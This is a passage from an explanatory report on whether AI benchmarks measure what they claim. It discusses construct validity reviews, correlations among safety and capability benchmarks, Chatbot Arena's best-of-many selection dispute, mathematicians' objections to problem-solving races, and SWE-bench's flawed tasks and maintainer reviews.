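Reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5 per cent of the benchmarks. Of the articles, 78.2 per cent defined the ability they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions to be contested; "harmlessness", for example, has many competing definitions. So only about 41 per cent of all the articles gave a widely agreed definition.

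Only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of the ability. That figure is generous, because it includes articles that merely suggested their design reflected what users want. About 35 per cent compared the results with those of similar benchmarks, a basic check for convergent evidence. Just 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

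Benchmark makers often chose items for convenience. In 12.3 per cent of cases they took all the items from easily available datasets, and in another 27 per cent they took some of them that way. This can subtly distort a test. For instance, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on the exam may not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-life tasks.

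Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations and tried them out on GSM8K.

| Recommendation | Assessment of GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | The makers name both the task and the ability, but don't separate reading comprehension from logical reasoning |
| Measure only that ability | Slips in arithmetic also lower the score; the test could accept a formula and let a program calculate the result |
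| Choose representative items | The writers worked from varied prompts and people checked the problems; reworded versions would help |
| State the limits of reused data | The makers wrote new problems, so this doesn't arise |
| Prepare for contamination | The makers should have kept some problems secret and added a marker that reveals copying |
| Compare models statistically | The makers ran the models several times and reported the variation |
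| Analyse the errors | The makers didn't |
| Justify the claim to validity | The makers explain how the set improves on earlier ones, but not how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning in general |

They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but that problems arise when people treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning. Because a dataset can support one interpretation and not another, it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid without saying what it is meant to measure.

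The review's exact percentages are uncertain because two experts independently coded a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference. Finally, it records what the authors wrote, not whether their tests work, so a benchmark could measure its target well without a written defense or fail despite a strong one.

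### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied the benchmarks themselves by collecting the results of 53 models on 56 of them, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They labelled each benchmark with one of 11 concepts, based on its makers' stated purpose for it. They then dropped eight benchmarks: four on which the leading models scored almost the same as the typical one, and four on which the scores seemed to depend on whether models followed the answer format.

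For the other 48, they checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models in the same order. Capability benchmarks usually did, but safety benchmarks often didn't. Among tests labelled "bias", "refusal" (declining harmful requests) or "safety detection" (recognising unsafe content), many pairs had a rank correlation near zero, and some were negatively correlated. A developer could therefore make a model look more or less biased by choosing a different bias test.

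In capability benchmarks, by contrast, scores on reasoning tests correlated with scores on knowledge tests about as strongly as with scores on other reasoning tests, so the results gave little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities. Only the summarisation results were distinct from the rest.

Desai and colleagues checked this with the models' answers to individual questions. They used a standard formula from educational testing, in which a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

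$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark, then used both versions to predict answers they had held back. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, separate abilities shouldn't improve the predictions much. The improvement in AUC, the measure that Zech and colleagues used for pneumonia, averaged 0.016 for pairs of reasoning tests and 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test. By this measure, reasoning tests differed slightly more from each other than from knowledge tests.

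The method can detect a real difference between benchmarks. Some benchmarks measure over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on these, and treating the two as separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062. Part of that improvement arises because a formula with one ability can't represent two tests that rank models in opposite orders, but the tests clearly measure different things.

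Test format mattered too, much as in result B of the invented table. Desai and colleagues found that, among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared format predicted agreement between tests better than a shared label did. The model rankings from one multiple-choice refusal test were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests with written answers. Among the bias tests, race and gender results from one benchmark agreed more closely than gender results from two different benchmarks.

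The most striking case was BBQ, a widely used bias test. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, but it may also just be bad at noticing that information is missing. To compare the two explanations, Desai and colleagues calculated

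$$T=\overline{|\rho|}_{\text{reasoning}}-\overline{|\rho|}_{\text{bias}},$$

where the two terms are BBQ's average rank correlations with the reasoning tests and with the other bias tests, ignoring the sign. The result was 0.15, with a 95 per cent range of 0.07 to 0.23, so accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning more closely than it tracked other measures of bias. This matters outside research because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

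### What correlations between models can't show

The correlations don't establish that BBQ measures reasoning or that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. Some models are better than others at nearly everything, so scores on tests of different abilities can be correlated. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age, even though height is not a measure of vocabulary.

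Suppose that a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of its general strength and a separate ability that only that test requires. If general strength has variance $\sigma_g^2$ across the models and each separate ability has variance $\sigma_s^2$, and all three are independent, the correlation between the tests is

$$\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_s^2}.$$

If the standard deviation of general strength is three times that of each separate ability, the correlation is 0.9. It is zero among models of equal general strength. The open models in the study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, so their general strength must have varied widely. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove its effect.

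BBQ accuracy may also rise with reasoning scores because companies that build stronger models put more effort into reducing bias. That could happen even if BBQ measured bias perfectly. The question about Maria and John makes the reasoning explanation plausible, but examining the wrong answers would be a better test. A model is biased if its mistakes favour the stereotype, but mistakes spread equally between John and Maria are probably just ordinary errors. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers report it less often than accuracy.

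The models aren't independent either, since many come from the same developers and learned from similar data. Scores on two tests can therefore rise together even if the tests don't require a common skill. Desai and colleagues allowed for related models when they estimated uncertainty, and they got similar results for models released before and after October 2024. The agreement between tests is therefore less likely to be an accident of one period, but these results don't explain it.

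Weak correlations are also hard to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl warned that when two tests disagree unexpectedly, either test may be flawed, or the assumption that they measure the same thing may be wrong. Some useful concepts are also deliberate mixtures. The Apgar score for newborns adds up five signs of health, such as pulse and breathing, which needn't rise and fall together. "Safety" may be such a mixture, so two good safety tests could disagree because they cover different parts of it. The low correlations are still a good reason not to substitute one safety score for another.

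### When a ranking is enough

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the papers on the Ladder and ImageNot, argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmarks serve mainly to rank methods. In Hardt's view, a stable ranking can be useful even if the score has no clear meaning.

This argument is strong when somebody has to choose between methods. Suppose one network design scores 76 per cent on a benchmark and another scores 79. A researcher choosing between them needs to know whether the second would also do better on the researcher's own pictures, not whether 79 per cent represents "visual understanding". The evidence from fresh test sets and from ImageNot suggests that such rankings often persist. The history of ImageNet also supports Hardt, since the dataset helped researchers find better networks despite its odd classes and doubtful labels.

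The 56-benchmark study even strengthens the argument for capabilities. If reasoning and knowledge tests put models in nearly the same order, a buyer who picks the wrong kind of test will usually still pick a good model. The lack of discriminant evidence therefore hardly matters to someone who only wants the strongest model, though it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to describe a model's reasoning. However, a high correlation across 53 models of very different sizes is only weak evidence that the tests would agree on the order of the best two.

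The same study is evidence against relying on rankings of model safety. If two bias tests rank models differently, a buyer needs to know what each test measures to decide which ranking to use. A ranking can be stable on new questions from one test and still fail to carry over to another test with the same name. Rankings persisted on new ImageNet pictures, but this is evidence only of stability within one test.

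A ranking also can't show that the best candidate is good enough. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who wrote that 80 per cent accuracy might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, while someone planning to eat a wild mushroom would want 99 per cent or more. If three programs identify poisonous mushrooms with 70, 80 and 90 per cent accuracy, even the best is too inaccurate to use. To decide whether a system is safe for a particular use, people need to know what its score means and have evidence that the test resembles that use.

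A claim that a model can reason needs the kind of evidence that Cronbach and Meehl described. Ranking first on a reasoning benchmark is not enough, because a model could rank first even if every model on the list reasoned badly. Hardt's argument is a good defence of benchmarks as tools for developing methods, but it doesn't cover the claims about abilities that companies and journalists often base on the scores.

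### Who decides what the name means?

Even a careful validation depends on how someone defines the quality being measured. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks on other people and one who also includes hidden hostility. Evidence that convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the other that it doesn't. JAFFE's users faced a similar choice between the expression the volunteer was asked to make and the one observers saw.

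Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that this choice is partly a question of power. They cite a study of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones. A test of "knowledge of the world" built this way rewards a model for knowing what the test's makers considered worth knowing. Once many people adopt such a test, its definition of knowledge becomes the standard, and the people the test serves badly usually had no part in writing it.

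A poorly defined benchmark may still help an engineer choose between two designs, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they say that missing evidence of validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless". Bean and colleagues found that the articles often lacked this evidence, which doesn't show that the tests don't work. But Branford and Kraft are right on their main point, that a benchmark's makers and the people affected by a system may mean different things by "fair", and better statistics can't settle which meaning to use.

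DecodingTrust-Fair, another benchmark in the 56-benchmark study, shows how much a score can depend on the definition of fairness. Given details such as age, education, race and gender, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and it loses points if its predictions differ between groups. A model whose predictions reflect real differences in income may therefore score worse. That is a flaw in the test if a fair model should predict incomes accurately, but not if it should give equal predictions for all groups. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disagreements like this are about values, and that people should debate them openly instead of hiding them in a choice of formula.

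Branford and Kraft describe a procedure, from a 2025 paper by Hanna Wallach and colleagues, that makes the choice of definition explicit. Benchmark makers start with the different things people mean by a word, choose one meaning for a stated purpose and write it down, and only then design the test. Others can then criticise the definition separately from the questions.

Suppose a team wants to build a bias benchmark for models that summarise job applications. It would first have to define bias, for instance as a change in the summary when only the applicant's name changes, and ask both applicants and employers whether that is the right concern. It would list the kinds of jobs and applicants the test should cover and sample from all of them. Before running any models, it would predict that the scores will match those from a separate audit of real summaries and will not simply rise with general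 reading ability. The team would then check a sample of wrong answers by hand to see whether they came from bias or from careless reading.

*Foundations of Validity* (Messick, 1993) criticises the older view of validity for neglecting the social consequences of acting on scores. On this view, if employers stopped reading job applications themselves because a model scored highly on the benchmark, the benchmark's makers would have to ask whether the score could justify that decision.

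All this takes a lot of work and computing power. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. They have published their results so that the makers of a new benchmark can run it on a few of the same models and compare. Bean and colleagues accept that few teams will manage everything on their checklist. They ask makers to publish the completed checklist with each benchmark and explain every item they skipped.

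## Why do researchers keep optimising benchmark scores?

Researchers keep trying to raise benchmark scores because a shared test is often the quickest way to learn whether a new method works, and because publications and sales now depend on the results. Shared tests let American funders compare rival speech and translation systems fairly for the first time. But they also reward small gains on old datasets, whether or not those gains help solve the target problem.

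### The common task method

John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, led a US government review of machine translation in the 1960s. He thought researchers were winning money with impressive theories of language but had produced little working technology, and he complained of "glamor and deceit". After the review, American funding for machine translation largely stopped for decades.

In the late 1980s DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, found a way to meet this complaint. It gave competing teams the same task, such as transcribing recorded speech, and the same training data. The government's standards institute kept the test data secret and scored every team's output by the same rule. For speech, the usual score is the word error rate,

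$$\frac{S+D+I}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of words spoken, and $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words that the system replaced, left out and added. A system that replaces six words in a hundred, misses three and invents one has an error rate of 10 per cent.

In what the linguist Mark Liberman calls the common task method, every team worked with the same data. Teams could no longer choose examples that flattered their own systems, and an official who knew no linguistics could see which system made the fewest mistakes. The losing teams could also copy the winner's idea and check whether it helped on the same data.

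Liberman observed that error rates under this method tend to fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor set by the task and the quality of the data. Suppose the error rate starts at 40 per cent, the floor is 5 per cent, and the gap between them shrinks by a fifth each year. After $t$ years the error rate is $5+35\times0.8^t$ per cent, which is 33 per cent after one year and about 16.5 per cent after five. Most of this progress comes from many small improvements, so a gain of one point can be a real contribution even if it looks trivial.

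DARPA had the money and authority to make the method normal in AI research. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that this helped machine learning displace symbolic AI, which relied on hand-written rules. University researchers adopted a looser version. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), graduate student David Aha created the UCI repository, which let anyone download standard datasets. But the repository had no secret test data or neutral scorer, so researchers scored their own models, as JAFFE's users did.

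Even this looser version makes claims easier to check. Nguyen points out that standard datasets and public code let other people quickly confirm or refute a claim, although differences in how they write the code can change the result.

### ImageNet and the rise of deep learning

The annual ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, is a clear example of a benchmark changing researchers' minds. The organisers kept the test labels secret and allowed five guesses per picture. The winner's error rate was 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. In 2012 the error rate of AlexNet, a deep neural network, was 15.3 per cent, while the runner-up's was 26.2 per cent.

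Many researchers had dismissed neural networks by 2012. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, Andrew Gordon Wilson says deep learning carried a stigma that only began to lift after striking results on a test everybody understood. He thinks the field might otherwise have taken many more years to accept it. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) also treats AlexNet as the widely accepted starting point of the change, and cites a review by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Hinton helped to build AlexNet, so the review isn't a neutral source, but the size of AlexNet's lead in 2012 is on record.

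The competition's share of the credit is harder to judge, because ImageNet also supplied more than a million labelled training pictures, and AlexNet needed both those pictures and fast graphics processors to work. Researchers might have built the same network with a large dataset and no contest, but it would probably have persuaded fewer people, because its developers would have had to choose their own test and which systems to compare it with.

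### Small gains on old datasets

Criticism of this way of working is nearly as old as the UCI repository. In *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (1993), the computer scientist Robert Holte tested 1R, a program that classifies every example by a single measurement, on 16 popular datasets. To choose the measurement, 1R tries each one in turn, divides its values into ranges, gives each range its most common label, and keeps the measurement that produces the fewest errors in training.

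One of the datasets describes 150 irises of three species by the length and width of their petals and sepals. A rule based only on petal width classifies 144 of them correctly. Holte found that, on most of the 16 datasets, 1R was only a few percentage points less accurate than a leading program that built elaborate decision trees. Researchers who used these datasets to demonstrate complicated methods were therefore competing for small gains in accuracy. A complicated method might still be much better on harder data, but researchers couldn't tell that from these datasets.

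The statistician David Hand made a broader argument in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006). Hand compared linear discriminant analysis, which dates from the 1930s, with the best published result on each of ten datasets. If $e_0$ is the error rate from always giving the most common label, $e_s$ is that of the simple method and $e_b$ is the best known, then the simple method achieves a share

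$$\frac{e_0-e_s}{e_0-e_b}$$

of the possible improvement. For a dataset on diabetes, the three error rates were 35.0, 22.1 and 19.8 per cent, so the old method achieved 85 per cent of the improvement. That was the lowest share of the ten.

Hand also argued that the last few points gained on a benchmark are the least likely to carry over to real use. A bank that predicts which borrowers will default trains its program on past customers, but the customers change, and the bank may later change its definition of default. Either change can easily outweigh a two-point advantage measured on old records.

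ImageNet shows the limits of this argument. Five random guesses among 1,000 classes would all be wrong for 99.5 per cent of pictures, while the 2017 winner's error rate was about 2.3 per cent. By Hand's measure, the 2011 winner had already achieved 76 per cent of the possible improvement, before deep learning arrived. But the remaining 24 per cent cut errors from one picture in four to about one in 40, a large difference to anyone who has to correct them. Hand's conclusion fits small tables of measurements better, because they contain less for a complex method to discover.

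Kiri Wagstaff's *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) criticised what researchers did after they had a score. Wagstaff surveyed 152 papers from a leading conference in 2011. Of the 148 that reported experiments, 55 used UCI data, and only one interpreted its results in terms of the field that the data came from. Wagstaff proposed that researchers aim for results outside machine learning, such as a life saved by a program's diagnosis or $100 million saved by better decisions.

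The survey shows that authors rarely returned to the original problem, but others may have done so later. Authors at a methods conference can reasonably leave applications to other people, and speech recognition, for example, did go from shared tests to daily use. This division of labour fails when nobody applies the methods, and Wagstaff had good reason to suspect that this was common.

### A few datasets, often borrowed

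*Reduced, Reused, and Recycled* (Koch, 2023) summarises a 2021 study by Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster that measured how narrow the choice of datasets had become. They took records of about 4,000 datasets and 40,000 papers from the website Papers with Code and sorted the papers into 137 communities that each worked on one task.

They measured concentration with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. If a community has $n$ datasets, and papers use dataset $i$ a total of $x_i$ times, with an average of $\bar x$, the index is

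$$G=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar x}.$$

The Gini index measures how concentrated dataset use is. It is 0 when papers use all the datasets equally and approaches 1 when there are many datasets but every paper uses the same one. If four datasets are used 70, 10, 10 and 10 times, the index is 0.45. Concentration rose between 2015 and 2020, although the trend was much weaker in language processing.

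The index can rise even if nobody changes datasets. In the example, adding four unused datasets raises it from 0.45 to 0.73. Koch reports that the trend remained after the team accounted for other explanations, including the growth of AI research. Even a rise caused by unused datasets would show that people were building new tests and their colleagues were ignoring them.

On average, researchers borrowed a dataset from another task 53 per cent of the time, much as those building expression classifiers borrowed JAFFE from a study of perception. More than half of the papers on generating images, for example, used datasets made for recognising faces or objects. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for over half of all use.

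Borrowing a dataset can spread its faults. MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M, which together made up 14.6 per cent of dataset use in face recognition, contained people's faces without their consent. Their makers withdrew them, but many researchers didn't hear about it and kept using them.

Koch says the study measured concentration but not its effects. One feared effect, adaptive overfitting, has been small on the image benchmarks that researchers have checked with new pictures. The greater danger is probably that a whole community neglects whatever its few datasets leave out. But some concentration is necessary, because researchers can't compare results if they all use different tests.

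The counts stop in June 2021, but Koch has since extended the argument with Peterson. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* reports that Koch and Peterson (2024) noticed that several approaches, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after about 2014. They partly blame benchmarks that reward only accuracy, which favour deep networks because developers can usually make these networks more accurate by making them larger. That may be so, but the decline alone isn't enough to show it, because researchers would also have dropped the older approaches if deep learning were simply better for most purposes.

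### What a high score earns

A doctoral student with six months to produce a paper has good reason to improve a known method and try to beat the record on a standard dataset. She can copy the rival scores from earlier papers, and a busy reviewer can see even a one-point gain in a table. If she built a new dataset instead, she would have to collect and label the examples, run the rival methods herself and persuade the reviewer that the task matters. Koch and Peterson conclude that where only record scores earn prestigious publications, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones".

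Interviews support the claim that work on data earns less credit. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 AI practitioners for a 2021 paper whose title quotes one of them: *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*. The same year, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, which gave people who make them a better chance of publication.

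A reviewer who relies on the table may also reward luck. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should judge work by its ideas, cites evidence that retraining a model with different random numbers can change its score by more than the reported gain. It recommends experiments that test whether an idea works for the reason its inventors give. These would be more informative, but reviewers would need more time to assess them, and saving time is a large part of a benchmark's appeal.

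Branford and Kraft describe benchmarks as a marketing tool, which gives companies a further reason to care about scores. One of their examples is from December 2024, when OpenAI advertised its o3 model partly by its score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for the problems, and the two organisations had agreed to keep this secret until OpenAI announced the model. OpenAI had also promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. None of this shows that it broke the promise, but outsiders had no way to check.

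Their other example is Llama 4, a family of models that Meta released in April 2025. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. One of those benchmarks was Chatbot Arena.

### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types in a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula also used for ranking players in sports. On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by $d$ points should win a share

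$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of the votes between them. A lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent, and a lead of 20 points about 53 per cent.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accuse the Arena's operators of letting a few large companies test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best one's score. From January to March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, and none from universities. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on the Arena.

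A short calculation shows why this inflates scores. Suppose a company tests $N$ versions that are all equally good, with a true score of 1,200, and each receives 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Chance then moves each measured score by about 11 points, the standard deviation. The highest of the $N$ scores will on average be

$$1200+11\,m_N,$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. The company can therefore expect to report about 1,222 for a model that deserves 1,200.

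In practice, some versions really are better than others. If their true scores also vary by 11 points, the top scorer of 27 will be about 31 points above the average. Half of that lead comes from being a better version, and the other half is luck.

Singh and colleagues claimed larger effects. In one passage of their paper, they report a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions, and in another, about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. That is close to the 14 points calculated above for those numbers, so the operators are probably right about the size of the effect.

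A few points can change a model's rank. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The leaderboard's operators objected that the margins of error overlap, and they are right that a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But a company that can discard the lower score without showing it to readers gains four places by chance.

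The operators also say the bias disappears as new votes arrive after release. New votes do dilute it. If a model has 3,000 votes from testing and gets 3,000 new ones, the lucky part of its lead falls by half. The operators promised that if a company tested more than ten versions of a model at once, they would mark its score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. The software developer Simon Willison complained that their first reply, on social media, had ignored the paper's most interesting point, that companies could choose their best version. The operators respond to this point in their longer reply, but they still let companies withhold the other scores.

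More votes don't remove a company's incentive to build versions for the Arena's voters. The operators argue that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is a fair defence if the voters want the same things as other users. But the Llama 4 version that reached second place was an experimental one, adjusted for conversation, that Meta had not released. When the operators added the released version, it ranked about 30 places lower.

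Singh and colleagues' other main complaint is that data from the Arena is shared unevenly. A company that runs its own model there sees every request that visitors send to that model, and entering more versions brings in more requests. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 per cent. These requests are useful for training because some recur. Of those sent in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January.

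To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, each with a different share from the Arena. A language model then judged whether each copy or Llama 3.1 8B gave better answers to 500 difficult Arena requests.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|
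| None | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 per cent | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 per cent | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, but accuracy on the knowledge test fell slightly. The operators reasonably object that no people voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show that a company could gain as much on the Arena itself. The experiment is still good evidence that training on Arena data helps a model handle Arena requests, and that the improvement may not extend to other tests.

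Part of the dispute is about what counts as an open model. The operators objected that the paper gave open models only 8.8 per cent of the leaderboard, and put the true share at 40.9 per cent. The paper's figure of 8.9 per cent covers only models whose makers publish everything needed to rebuild them. Adding models with downloadable weights gives 38.6 per cent, close to the operators' figure. The two sides also disagree about whether the testing policy was secret. The operators say that they published it in March 2024 and that any developer may test as many versions as the site can handle. Larger companies would still benefit most from this policy, because they have more versions to test.

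### When the problem is a famous theorem

AI companies also compete to solve open problems in mathematics, and the people who posed those problems object. In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that using these problems as a benchmark harms their subject. According to Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, the statement came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics.

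The medallists describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem almost certainly had a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the idea and connecting it to their own work, until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI systems will produce answers faster than people can absorb them, and that companies will rush to announce them without crediting earlier work. They also worry about students, who develop their skills by working on problems.

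Their argument resembles Goodhart's law, since a solution may stop being a reliable sign of understanding once companies aim directly for solutions. But a proved theorem is valuable in itself, unlike the answers to a benchmark's questions, and other mathematicians can build on it whoever proved it. The statement also includes no measurements of the predicted harm, which would be difficult to collect so soon.

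The mathematician Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the medallists' letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) objects that many mathematicians, including Gowers, care most about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that end, so for them a solution isn't a proxy. Gowers still accepts that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, Gowers tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but discovered that repeatedly taking differences between successive powers eventually gives a constant, which made later lessons on polynomials much easier. A child who could ask a machine for the proof might never make that discovery.

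In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) compares such discoveries to browsing library shelves. He recalls that people looking for one book would often find a better one beside it, and that this largely stopped when they began searching online. The comparison suggests that the medallists are right to expect a loss, but also that people may accept it for convenience.

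Two further replies appeared in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen, who works for one of the companies involved, argues that mathematicians have always relied on results they don't fully understand. For example, the proof that classifies the finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects mathematicians to study machine-made proofs just as selectively, and thinks they will have to decide more carefully what is worth understanding.

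M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists that understanding matters more than results but finds their complaint about companies naive. Universities judge young mathematicians by their publication lists, departments count papers and citations, and journals compete for results. Doğan thinks it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He regrets that 25 of the most respected people in mathematics did not use the occasion to ask for different rewards.

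## How well do today's scores predict useful work?

Benchmark scores from 2025 and 2026 are a good guide to which language models are much stronger than others, but they poorly predict how much of a job a model can finish on its own. Most of the evidence is about agents, which are models that do tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser or code editor.

Progress has continued despite the gap. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics. *The Epoch Brief* for October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a strategy video game that the best models could barely win in the spring. By autumn, GPT-6 Astra won it 98 per cent of the time. *The Epoch Brief* for November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that a model with downloadable weights built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score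 of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access, tried the same model on practical jobs and called it a fully capable AI engineer. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, with important gaps.

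### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Researchers have studied software most closely because a computer can run a program and check what it does. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a bug report or feature request that a programmer addressed by changing the code and adding tests for the change.

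The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the change, and writes a patch, which is a set of edits to that code. A program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in the first group failed before the programmer's change and passed after it, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. Tests in the second group passed before and after the change, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else. The patch succeeds only if every test in both groups passes.

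The best model in the original paper solved about 2 per cent of the tasks. But some tasks were unfair because the report left out details that the tests required. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 programmers review 1,699 of the tasks. The programmers flagged 38 per cent for vague descriptions and 61 per cent for tests that might reject a correct patch. OpenAI and the benchmark's makers then released 500 of the sounder tasks as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33 per cent on these, compared with 16 per cent on the original set.

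By late 2025 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting results on the benchmark because leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes, a sign of contamination, and because many of the remaining tasks were still faulty. OpenAI had re-examined 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve reliably, and found serious problems in at least 59.4 per cent of them. In one, the tests called a new function by a name that didn't appear in the issue report.

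That share is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole set. A model that solved every sound task but couldn't guess the missing requirements would score about 84 per cent, so the record was already close to the highest fair score. OpenAI's rival Anthropic held that record, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to drop the benchmark. But the tasks are public, and anyone can check whether they are faulty.

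OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 80.3 per cent on that too, according to *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*, on the news site LeoDex. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists nine benchmarks that OpenAI charted when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and none of them is a version of SWE-bench.

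### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to merge into the shared code. They consider whether a patch works, but also whether other people can read it, whether it comes with its own tests and whether it fits the rest of the project. SWE-bench checks only whether the patch works.

METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, compared automated tests with human review on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model released early that year, passed the original programmers' tests on 38 per cent of the tasks. When METR's reviewers read the model's patches, they found none that a maintainer could have merged unchanged. They estimated that the passing patches needed 20 to 30 minutes of repair, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

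METR followed this with a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written patches, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 per cent would become 50 per cent. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

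The agents had one attempt and could not revise their patches in response to criticism, as human contributors normally do. The result therefore measures how much passing the benchmark differs from having a patch accepted by a maintainer, and a current agent that received the maintainer's comments might do much better. Acceptance also rose with newer models, though more slowly than the test scores.

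### Do programmers finish sooner?

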